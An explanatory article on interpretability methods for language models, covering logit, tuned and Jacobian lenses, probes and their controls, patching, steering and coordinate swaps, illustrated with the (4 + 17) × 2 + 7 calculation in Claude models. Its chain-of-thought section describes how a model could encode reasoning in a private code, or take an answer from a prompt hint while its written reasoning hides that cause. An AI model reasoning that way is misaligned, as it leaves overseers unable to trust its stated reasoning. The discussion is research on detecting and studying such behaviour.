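# How the internal computations of neural networks unfold over time, and whether their outputs reflect it

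## What counts as time inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its settings, called weights, come from training on examples, so no programmer decides what the intermediate calculations stand for. Researchers can record those calculations, and much of the research on them tests whether a network computes one thing first and then uses it to compute the next. Most of the evidence comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots. These models also write text about their own reasoning, which may or may not match what researchers find inside.

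"First" and "next" need a sequence to refer to, and a network has several.

### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their parts. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. From then on it holds one vector at each token position, called the hidden state or the residual stream.

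A stack of layers then changes the hidden states, one layer at a time. Each layer makes two additions. Attention collects information from the hidden states at the same position and at earlier positions, never from later ones. A feedforward network then works on the single position by itself. Write h(l, i) for the hidden state after layer l at position i. Then

h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a + f

where attention computes a from h(l−1, 1) up to h(l−1, i), and the feedforward network computes f from h(l−1, i) + a.

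A forward pass is one run through all the layers. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the hidden state at the first layer encodes little more than which token is at that position, while at the last layer a fixed matrix turns it directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. It adds this token to the end of the text and runs another forward pass, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

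### Depth, position and repetition

The most obvious sequence in a neural network is the order of its layers. Layer 20 processes the output of layer 19, and each layer has its own weights, so each step is a different operation.

Token position runs along the text from left to right. Information travels forward along it, but as *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) points out, a layer reads earlier positions only as they stood one layer below. The early layers at later words therefore cannot use what the network computes in its late layers at an earlier word. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, illustrate this limitation with a story about a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In earlier experiments on the model Gemma2-9B, the hidden state at an ambiguous word such as "bank" was still a mixture of both meanings in the early layers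 and settled on the river only deep in the network. The early layers at later words could not use that result. When asked whether the man would find a cash machine at this bank, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that he very likely would, although it had just given advice about river banks. Mozer and colleagues note that newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

A model can get around the restriction by writing a token, which re-enters at the bottom of the stack. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) estimates how much serial computation a model can do without writing one. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, each with at most two inputs, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the upper bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text.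 At the maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the second term is 340, which raises the bound by only 3%, because attention processes all the earlier positions in parallel. In a recurrent network, which passes a state from each token to the next, the bound grows in proportion to T. The architecture sets these upper bounds, and a trained model may use far less serial computation.

The remaining sequence is repetition, in which a looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. Adding depth to an ordinary transformer adds weights, but *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) describes looping as a way to add computation without adding weights. Because every round applies the same rule, it is natural to ask whether the state is settling down from one round to the next. That question has a less obvious meaning for ordinary layers, which apply different rules.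 In the older recurrent networks, repetition and position coincide because the network applies the same rule once per input, s(t) = f(s(t−1), x(t)), where s is the state and x the input.

None of these sequences is clock time. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), a study of how fast servers answer, describes how a model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, then generates the output tokens one by one. Layer 10 therefore handles the first and last words of a prompt at the same moment. Servers can also store results and reuse them when another request opens with the same text, in which case the vectors that attention reads for the opening words were computed before the question arrived. In *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), a later loop for one token runs at the same time as an earlier loop for the next token. Mozer and colleagues treat execution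 steps as a separate dimension for this reason. During training, a single step covers every position in the text, whereas in ordinary generation the step and the position advance together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Researchers have to establish the order of events separately for each sequence, such as the network's layers or the text it writes. If a partial result appears at layer 12 and the final result at layer 20, the model may still write the final result first and explain it afterwards. A model may also write its steps in perfect order even though its hidden state contained the answer before it wrote the first one.

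### Four claims about one sum

A model is asked "What is (4 + 17) × 2?" and must reply immediately with a single number. The obvious method is to compute 21 first and then double it. Someone who says that the model "gets 21 and then 42" may mean that 21 can be decoded from the hidden states, that 21 consistently appears before 42, that the later computation uses the 21, or that the model's output reports these steps. These claims are listed from weakest to strongest, and each needs its own evidence.

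To test decodability, a researcher runs the model on many problems of the form (a + b) × c, trains a probe (a small classifier) to predict a + b from the hidden state, and then checks the probe on new problems. High accuracy doesn't prove that the network computed a + b. The hidden state also contains the 4 and the 17, so a probe that can add will find 21 even if the network never computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the target, and that a sufficiently flexible probe may reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Even if the network did compute 21, the probe's success doesn't show whether it did so before computing 42. The 21 might become decodable at the same layer as the 42, or before it in some problems and after it in others.

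To claim that a network computing 2 × (4 + 17) reaches 21 before 42, a researcher needs to find the layer at which each number becomes decodable, and to do the same for many similar problems. Suppose the intermediate sum nearly always becomes decodable around layer 12 and the final answer around layer 20. The researcher still has to make sure that the two probes are comparable, because an easier target will cross any threshold sooner. Even a clean result doesn't show that the network uses the 21. It could double 4 and 17 separately and add 8 to 34, with 21 as a by-product that no later layer uses.

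A network can contain information of this kind that its output does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports on trials in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a probe on the last layer recovered the right value in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

Showing that a network uses an intermediate value requires an intervention. The standard method is patching, which replaces part of a hidden state with a value from another run. Suppose the original run has an intermediate value of 21 and an answer of 42, and the other run is (4 + 26) × 3, with an intermediate value of 30 and an answer of 90. The researcher copies the part that carries the 30 into the original run. If the output changes from 42 to 60, the later layers have doubled the new sum. If it changes to 90, the patch has carried over the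 other run's whole answer, and the researcher can't tell from the test whether the network used the 21. The two outcomes can be told apart because the runs have different multipliers.

A probe is a poor guide to where such a patch should go. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe for true and false statements, split the hidden state into separate features, and removed selected groups of them. Removing features chosen partly by their activity flipped the model's behaviour only 17.6% of the time, though this was nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's direction.

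A network can use information that seems impossible to decode, so each of the four claims does not always imply the one before it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which treat small pieces of an image as tokens, on counting objects. At the last layer, probes easily read the count from the tokens for pieces that showed objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. At the middle layers, patching them changed the prediction, although probes recovered little of the count there. A probe may miss information that is present because it is the wrong kind of probe.

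Suppose patching has confirmed the route through 21. The model may output only "42", which doesn't describe the route. Similarly, in *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers' readout of Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states while it counted to five showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. If asked how it got 42, the first model may reply that it added 4 and 17 and doubled the result. That is correct, but a model trained on schoolbooks would probably say the same even if it had added 8 and 34. Evidence that a report reflects the computation has to come from cases where the internal route differs, naturally or through an intervention, and the report changes with it.

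### The chain of thought as state and as explanation

When a model is allowed to write before it answers, the reasoning text it produces is called its chain of thought. Once the model has written "4 + 17 = 21", every later forward pass takes 21 as input, like any other token. The text thus becomes part of the computation, and to a human reader it also looks like an explanation of that computation.

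*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) separates the two roles with a thought experiment. A person sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person forgets everything since entering the room, which leaves just enough time to look at the board, think, and add a single word. Anyone in this position would start to leave notes, such as a partial sum, an abbreviation, or a private mark. Several calculations might go into one word. An onlooker would see the words but not the calculations, and could easily misunderstand the words too.

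The person corresponds to the model and the ten seconds to one forward pass. In symbols, S(0) is the user's text, M is the model, and each pass adds one token to the end:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

Levy and colleagues call the growing text a state, in the computer science sense of the information a process needs to continue.

The memory wipe is a simplification, because serving systems keep vectors from earlier positions and add a new entry in every layer for each generated token, as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes. Levy and colleagues reply that the model could rebuild all of these vectors from the text alone. In a shorter version of the paper, they adjust the analogy so that before each interval the person goes through the board from the beginning and redoes the thinking that led to every word. The text therefore determines what the next pass has to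 work with, but much of this material is the redone thinking, which an onlooker never sees.

Suppose the problem is to find the ninth number in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The person writes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 on the board. The calculation depends on these numbers, but they are only the results of the additions, which the board doesn't show. A person who can do two additions in ten seconds might write only every other number. Or the person might write 11, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 23, 31, 44, subtracting ten from each number before calculating and adding ten again before writing. This method works just as well, but an onlooker who doesn't know about the added ten will read the wrong numbers.

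The argument is that models could write in a private code; it does not show that any existing model does. Levy and colleagues allow that training on vast amounts of ordinary language may instead incline models to store their intermediate results in words used in their ordinary sense. Google's *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that both the additional passes and the content of the text matter. Meaningless filler in place of reasoning helped models recall facts, presumably because it gave them more computation before the answer. The benefit levelled off below that of real reasoning, in which the models wrote down related facts that made the right one easier to retrieve.

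The answer can therefore depend on the text without the text describing the computation accurately, and vice versa. When the numbers are shifted by ten, the answer depends on everything on the board, but the board describes the calculation wrongly. In the reverse case, the model's hidden states have already gone from 21 to 42 before it writes anything. If it then writes "4 + 17 = 21, and twice that is 42", the description is accurate, but the answer would still be 42 without it.

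A model can depend on its text in more than one sense. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether the model needs the text, which researchers test by cutting it short, from whether the text constrains what follows, which they test by inserting an error and checking whether the model carries it forward. Neither test establishes whether the text accurately describes the model's computation. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) selects cases in which the model appears to use its text, but acknowledges that the text may still omit parts of the relevant computation.

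Researchers disagree about how much a text can omit and still be a faithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Together they require the text to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how these led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that any explanation in words is a compression, and that a text that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since the first paper does not require a one-to-one match with the internal computation either. Whether an omission is misleading depends on which factor is missing. "4 + 17 = 21, so 42" leaves out how the network added 4 and 17, but hardly anyone would call it misleading for that. If the prompt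 had contained the remark "I think the answer is 42" and the model had adopted that answer, the same words would leave out the actual cause.

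## Reading and altering a hidden state

All three claims are about the hidden state: that 21 is decodable, that it appears before 42, and that the network uses it. In Gemma-3-4B, a language model with 34 layers, each hidden state is a list of 2,560 unlabeled numbers. Researchers can use a lens or a probe to translate the list into something readable, or they can alter it and see what happens to the output.

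### Lenses

The cheapest tool is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a hidden state h from any layer and treats it as if it came from the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it produces an output. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the rescaled h, number by number, and adding up the products gives that token's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list.

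The last hidden state equals h plus everything the later layers add to it, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) give two reasons the lens can fail. What the later layers add may be far from zero on average, and a network may represent the same thing in different directions at different layers. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the last word the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured certain words, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a model with 160 million weights differed from those of a related model with 12 billion by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

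Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes h through a trained map:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Each layer has its own square matrix A and vector b. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and adjust A and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. This requires no labeled data, because the model's output is the target.

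The Jacobian lens dates from July 2026, when Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also puts a matrix in front of the output step, but one that they calculate from the network's derivatives instead of training it to match the output:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

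The term ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t) is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final hidden state at position t′ changes with the j-th number of h at position t. The average includes later positions because a hidden state can affect words the model writes later. In practice, the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

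The averaging matters because the derivatives on a single prompt reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word and how it is using the concept at that moment. If a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, for example, strengthening "spider" in the middle layers may mainly raise the score of "eight". Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts largely removes the link to "eight" but keeps the link between the "spider" direction and the word "spider". The resulting J is a fixed approximation and doesn't predict what the later layers will do on any particular prompt.

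Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but found that as few as 10 sequences gave better results than the other two lenses. *U-Space* (2026) applies the same kind of average to a model's uncertainty. It reports that the matrix is specific to one version of a model but doesn't depend on the task, so a researcher can estimate it once from unlabelled text.

### How the lenses compare

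On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through and never ranked "Mars" first. It is trained to predict the final output, so it learns to do so as early as possible. In the early layers, its matrix A had almost no effect, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the bias b, which is the same for every input.

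Gurnee and colleagues also assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate word. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. These are the inventors' own tests, and the results were different for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did this best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for studying when the prediction forms.

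*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, repeats the comparison on one prompt with an open model, Gemma-3-4B. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

In roughly the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens produces mostly noise, and it is unclear whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to find it. The lens can also identify only concepts that are a single token. In a text about blackmail, it gave "black" and "ext". A variant called the template lens, which averages the hidden states at the ends of passages that lead up to a chosen word, did find "blackmail", but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The Jacobian lens also produces only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight"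 may all be present without any sign of how the model relates them.

Averaging over contexts also has a drawback. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found that when Gemma-3-4B read the token for a country, the Jacobian lens ranked that country's name first or second from layer 1 on. For the words in their antonym and translation tasks, the word itself ranked only about 200th at layer 4, and words with more dictionary senses ranked worse. Their explanation is that the average keeps only the effects a word has consistently across contexts, and a word such as "flat", with 24 listed senses, has few consistent effects until the context has settled its meaning.

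Anyone who searches dozens of layers and positions for an expected word will sometimes find it by luck. Zahedi and colleagues therefore also counted how often a wrong word of the same kind reached the lens's top five. For a question about the state that contains Dallas, the wrong word might be California. At the last token, a wrong word reached the top five for up to 16% of questions at a given layer, so a rate of 20% for the right word would mean very little.

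### Probes and their controls

A lens produces only words, and many properties have no convenient word. A probe can look for any property for which the researcher has labelled examples. The simplest kind multiplies each number in h by a trained weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. This flexibility makes a probe easy to fool, so the result depends on its controls. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, use several of them in a study of whether a model's final answer is decodable while it is still reasoning. (Such a probe may instead pick up the word the model is about to write.)

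A probe must be tested on items it was not trained on. The training and test items must come from different problems, because two positions in the same text share much of their content. Han and colleagues trained probes of increasing size to predict the final answer from hidden states recorded before the reasoning began. Accuracy on the training items rose from 30.0% for the smallest probe to 95.9% for the largest, which had 6.3 million weights. But the large probes had memorised their examples, since every probe scored between 15.7% and 19.3% on new items, where guessing would give 17.6%.

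Retraining a probe on shuffled labels should bring its accuracy down to chance. When it doesn't, the assumed chance level is wrong. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, a probe predicted which answer option a model would mention next, with an expected chance level of one third. With shuffled labels the probe still reached 42.6%, because models tend to discuss options in order and some labels are more common than others. Han and colleagues left that experiment out of their main evidence.

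In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to test the probe's own capacity. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, a high score shows that the probe can memorize the label for each word. The relevant measure is how far the probe's score on the real property exceeds its score on the control task.

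These controls guard against finding something that isn't there, but researchers can also plant a signal to check whether the probe misses something that is. Han and colleagues added a vector for the correct answer to the hidden states of the model Qwen3.5-4B and retrained the probe. The probe found the answer in 97.5% of cases with the vector at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of the strength and 24.9% at about a thirtieth. Without the vector it scored 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. The probe could therefore detect even a weak signal of the planted kind, though the network could still hold the answer in another form that this probe would miss.

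A probe can also miss information because its training has failed. When Han and colleagues tried a different type of probe on Qwen3-8B, some probes had a larger error after training than before. The team reported no result for that condition, following a rule set beforehand.

### Patching, ablation and steering

In its simplest form, patching replaces the whole hidden state at one layer and position with the one from another prompt (h′ = h_other). The two prompts should match token by token except for the item under test. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B a series of countries with their capitals, ending in Russia, and replaced the hidden state at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. Patching at layers up to 21 changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo. Patching from layer 22 onward had no effect, because the model had already copied the necessary information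 from the country's token to later tokens. A failed patch at layer 25 would therefore not show whether the model had used the country earlier.

A successful patch needs controls too, since any large disturbance may change an output. Han and colleagues took the hidden state at layer 20 of Qwen3.5-4B just before the model named one candidate answer, and replaced it with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases. This fell to 8.6% with a state from a random position in the same text, 0.6% with a state from before another mention of the original candidate, and 0.3% with random noise of the same size as the real change. The effect therefore depended on the candidate. Han and colleagues say this is close to what one would expect, however, because the complete state just before a word must contain what the later layers need to produce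 that word.

Finer interventions change only one direction in the hidden state. A lens supplies such directions. For the logit lens, a word's direction is its row in W_U, and for the Jacobian lens it is the word's row in the product W_U J. A small example shows the arithmetic. Take a hidden state with three numbers, and directions of length 1 for "spider" and "ant":

h = (4.6, 0.8, 5), v_spider = (1, 0, 0), v_ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

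Ablation removes what h contains along a direction: h′ = h − (h · v) v. The dot product h · v_spider is 4.6, so ablating "spider" leaves (0, 0.8, 5). The "spider" and "ant" directions overlap, so this also reduces the dot product with "ant" from 3.4 to 0.64. If the output gets worse, it depended on something along the ablated direction. Subtracting a vector of the same length in a random direction shows how much damage any change of that size would do.

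Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state h to get h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding the "ant" direction with α = 2 gives (5.8, 2.4, 5). The direction can come from a lens or from the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting prompts.

In Gemma-3-4B, the best source for the direction depends on the purpose. Zahedi and colleagues pushed the last token's hidden state towards a chosen word, such as the capital of another country. With logit-lens directions, the word became the top prediction in at least 90% of cases from layers 6 to 8 onwards, depending on the task. Jacobian-lens directions reached that rate only from layers 22 to 30 onwards. The logit-lens direction is the one the output step uses to score the word, and the layers in between pass it on almost unchanged. Making the model say "Tokyo" in this way therefore doesn't show that it ever uses Tokyo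 in its own computations.

### The coordinate swap

To find out whether a network computes with a concept, a researcher can exchange it for another and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. Gurnee and colleagues do this with the formula

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of the matrix V are the directions for the two words. The pair c = (c₁, c₂) contains the amounts of each direction that add up to the closest approximation of h, and σ swaps the two amounts. Multiplying h by the pseudoinverse of V, which replaces the ordinary inverse when a matrix is not square, gives c.

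In the example, c₁ × (1, 0, 0) + c₂ × (0.6, 0.8, 0) has to match only the first two numbers of h, because both directions have a zero in the third position. The second number requires 0.8 × c₂ = 0.8, so c₂ = 1. The first requires c₁ + 0.6 = 4.6, so c₁ = 4. The hidden state therefore contains four units of "spider" and one of "ant". A plain dot product would have given 3.4 for "ant", most of which comes from the overlap with "spider".

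Exchanging the amounts turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), a difference of (−3, 3). The change to the hidden state is

−3 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (−1.2, 2.4, 0)

so h′ = (3.4, 3.2, 5). The third number, which stands for everything else the model holds at that position, is the same as before. The length of the vector hasn't changed either, because both directions have the same length.

Researchers can also multiply the change. Doubling it gives (2.2, 5.6, 5), which corresponds to −2 units of "spider" and 7 of "ant". In a test on Claude with countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the change raised successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192. But −2 units of "spider" may never occur when the model runs normally.

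"Swap" can mean different operations. Zahedi and colleagues remove the dot product along the old direction and add s times its size along the new one, without removing what was already along the new direction. With s = 1, this turns the example into (2.76, 4.48, 5). They mostly use s = 2 or s = 4. Swap strengths from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

Replacing one country with another at its own token, using Jacobian-lens directions and s = 2, made Gemma-3-4B give the new country's capital in 73% of cases. The same method worked in 45% of cases for products and the companies that make them. At the same layers, logit-lens directions worked in 2% and 16% of cases respectively, and random changes of equal size in at most 1%. Gurnee and colleagues also found that Jacobian-lens directions worked best for swaps, and used them to test the two-step and arithmetic reasoning of Claude models.

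A failed swap is weak evidence that a concept plays no part. In the antonym and translation tasks, swaps succeeded in at most 7% of cases with either lens, but copying the complete hidden state for the new word succeeded in 80% and 88%. The hidden state contained information that the model used but the lens directions missed. Before a swap, it is worth checking that the lens ranks the word highly at the word's own token.

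### Choosing a tool

| Question | Tool | What a false positive looks like | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the model predict if it stopped here? | Logit lens in late layers, tuned lens earlier | A common word that the tuned lens gives for almost any input | Readings from unrelated prompts |
| Which unspoken concepts can the model put into words? | Jacobian lens | The expected word turns up once among hundreds of readings | Frequency of a wrong word of the same kind |
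| Can one decode a property that has no one-word name? | Probe | The probe memorises items, learns which labels are common, or does the calculation itself | New items, shuffled labels, control task |
| Does the output depend on this layer and position? | Patching | Any large disturbance would have the same effect | A donor state with the same value, noise of equal size |
| Does the network need this direction? | Ablation | General damage to the model | A random direction, removed by the same amount |
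| Can this direction control the output? | Steering | The added vector passes straight to the output as a word | An outcome other than the added word itself |
| Does the network compute with this concept? | Coordinate swap | The model says the new word instead of drawing a conclusion from it | An expected answer that differs from the new word |

To study how a model computes (4 + 17) × 2, one would first look for 21 and 42 in its hidden states with the logit and Jacobian lenses, which need no labelled data. If neither number shows up, one would then train a probe. Where one of these methods seems to find a number, copying in the hidden state from another calculation shows whether the output depends on the state at that location. Replacing only the representation of 21 with that of 30 shows whether the output depends on the number itself.

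### When an intervention creates an unnatural state

All of these interventions assume that the network treats the altered hidden state as it would a natural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose all natural states of one kind lie within a circle of radius r around the origin, including one at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). A patch that takes its first coordinate from the first state and its second from the other creates the state (r, r). This state is r√2 from the origin, 41% farther than the edge of the circle, although each coordinate is individually normal. Grant, Han and colleagues prove that repeated patching of this kind will eventually produce states outside any natural region except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. They also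 measured such departures in widely used methods, including sparse autoencoders, which rebuild hidden states from learned features.

A departure may be harmless. If the next step multiplies h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and v does not affect the network's behavior. A departure is harmful when the unnatural state activates a route through the network that normal inputs never use, and this route happens to produce the expected answer. The researcher then sees the intervention succeed and draws the wrong conclusion about how the network works.

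Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such routes into four language models to see whether anyone could detect them. The routes are inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushes later layers outside their normal range. By switching the routes off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which interventions had succeeded because of them. The distance between the altered state and the nearest natural ones, the obvious warning sign, failed to identify these interventions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in a task about choosing "he" or "she", so the misleading interventions tended to stay closer to natural states than the sound ones.

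Their own test reruns the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it shows in normal runs with the same output, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

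Optimised interventions deserve the most suspicion. Distributed alignment search trains a change of coordinates to find the part of the hidden state that carries a chosen variable, and any change that produces the expected output counts as a success. In the "he" or "she" task, when the hidden routes pushed single neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on those routes.

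Liu and Chen planted these routes themselves, and ordinary models may contain few of them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one experiment on subject-verb agreement. In that experiment, Liu and Chen had prevented the search from using the directions that carry the information. An intervention that passes the neuron-range test can still work through an abnormal combination of individually normal values.

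## Finding the order of steps within one forward pass

When a model answers "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =" with its next token, the whole calculation has to take place in the layers of one forward pass. To find out whether it happens in steps, a researcher has to read and replace the intermediate results, 21 and 42, at many depths. Changing a value has no effect before the network has computed it or after it has finished using it. The depths at which a change affects the answer therefore show when the network uses that value.

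### The procedure

The task needs an intermediate value that the researcher knows in advance. For a lens, the value has to be a single token, and it should appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the intermediate value is "spider" and the answer is 8. The model has to answer correctly without writing any reasoning first, because writing out steps would spread the computation over several forward passes.

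The model may also produce the answer without using the intermediate value. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) screened for such shortcuts in questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate value is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped a question if the model also gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is", which would suggest that it was naming a famous spouse. They also dropped it if the model answered "The spouse of Imagine is" correctly, since it might then link the song directly to Yoko Ono. The screen can still miss cases where the model has memorised the answer to the complete question as a single fact.

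The researcher then notes the layer where the intermediate value becomes decodable and the layer where the answer does, using the same criterion for both, such as first place in a lens's ranking. Comparing the two layers within each prompt is safer than comparing averages across prompts, because the tool may detect the intermediate value in some prompts and the answer in others.

For the intervention, the researcher replaces "spider" with "ant" in a narrow band of layers, checks whether the answer becomes 6, and repeats this for other bands. The replacement has to imply a different answer. Exchanging "spider" for "scorpion" would show nothing, because scorpions also have eight legs. The researcher then runs through the same bands again, this time exchanging the answers 8 and 6 directly. Three explanations predict different results:

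| How the network gets the answer | Effect of changing the intermediate value | Effect of changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It computes the intermediate value and then uses it | Changes the output in earlier layers, until the next step has used the value | Changes the output only in later layers |
| It computes the intermediate value as a by-product | None at any depth | Changes the output only in later layers |
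| The direction for the intermediate value already contains part of the answer | Changes the output at the same depths as changing the answer | Changes the output at the same depths as changing the intermediate value |

Swapping the answers should have little effect in the earlier layers because the hidden state contains little of the 8 to swap until the network has computed it.

### 21, then 42, then 49

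Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the model correctly answers 49. They read the hidden state at the last token with the Jacobian lens and numbered the layers from 0 to 100 by percentage depth in the network. In the first third of the network, the lens showed none of these three numbers. All three then rose together in the lens's ranking of tokens until about layer 71, where 21 reached first place. The number 42 replaced it about eight layers later, and 49 came first only in the final layers.

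The eight-point gap between 21 and 42 is narrow. The team measured 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart on this scale, so the gap spans only two measurements. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited him to write, Neel Nanda finds the order convincing but says the spacing makes it less clear how sharp the division is. The three numbers rise together at first, so a looser criterion than first place might have shown no order.

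The late arrival of 49 is weak evidence of a further step, because in the last layers the lens shows whatever token the model is about to write. In an experiment that avoids this problem, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, then "seven", and only then the rest of "crookedly". The result of the subtraction therefore appeared after the result of the squaring, even though the model was about to write neither.

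An appendix to the paper reports a patching check that doesn't use the lens. The researchers averaged the hidden states at a given layer over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value v, and did the same for prompts in which it was 21. They then added the difference to the hidden state of the original prompt:

h′ = h + m(v) − m(21)

where m(v) is the average for the value v. If the later layers double the new sum and add 7, the answer should move towards 2v + 7, which is 67 for v = 30. The team applied the change at one layer at a time and compared the score of the new answer with that of 49. They repeated the procedure for the 42, where the expected answer is v + 7, and for the 49 itself.

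Changing the 21 at around layer 71 reversed the model's preference, but changing it at earlier or later layers had no effect. Changing the 42 worked at around layer 79, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. These depths match the lens readings. The result also suggests that the 21 is not a by-product, since changing a by-product would leave the answer at 49.

The average m(v) could carry some information about the answer as well as the first sum, because prompts with a larger first sum also tend to have larger results. But if that information explained the patch's effect, the patch should also have worked in the late layers, where the answer is clearest, and it did nothing there.

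Another test substituted the same number for two different values. When the team replaced 42 with 63 in the upper half of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's top prediction became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63 instead, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The inserted number was the same, so it can't have contained the answer in both cases. The later layers must have processed it differently depending on which value it replaced.

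The network's steps can differ from those taught in school. The lens also showed the word "doubled", while 2 never appeared as a separate concept, which suggests that the network had merged "times" and "2" into one operation. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, the correct result of 21 × 3 + 7.

The first addition is harder to follow. The 21 was already computed when it appeared in the lens readings, and swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the addition happens in a part of the hidden state that the lens doesn't read, but their swaps are unreliable for small numbers in general. In the test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps at normal strength succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none of 48 for numbers. The order 21, 42, 49 therefore shows the results of the steps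 but little about how the network carries out each one. A network can compute even a single addition, such as 36 + 59, along parallel routes.

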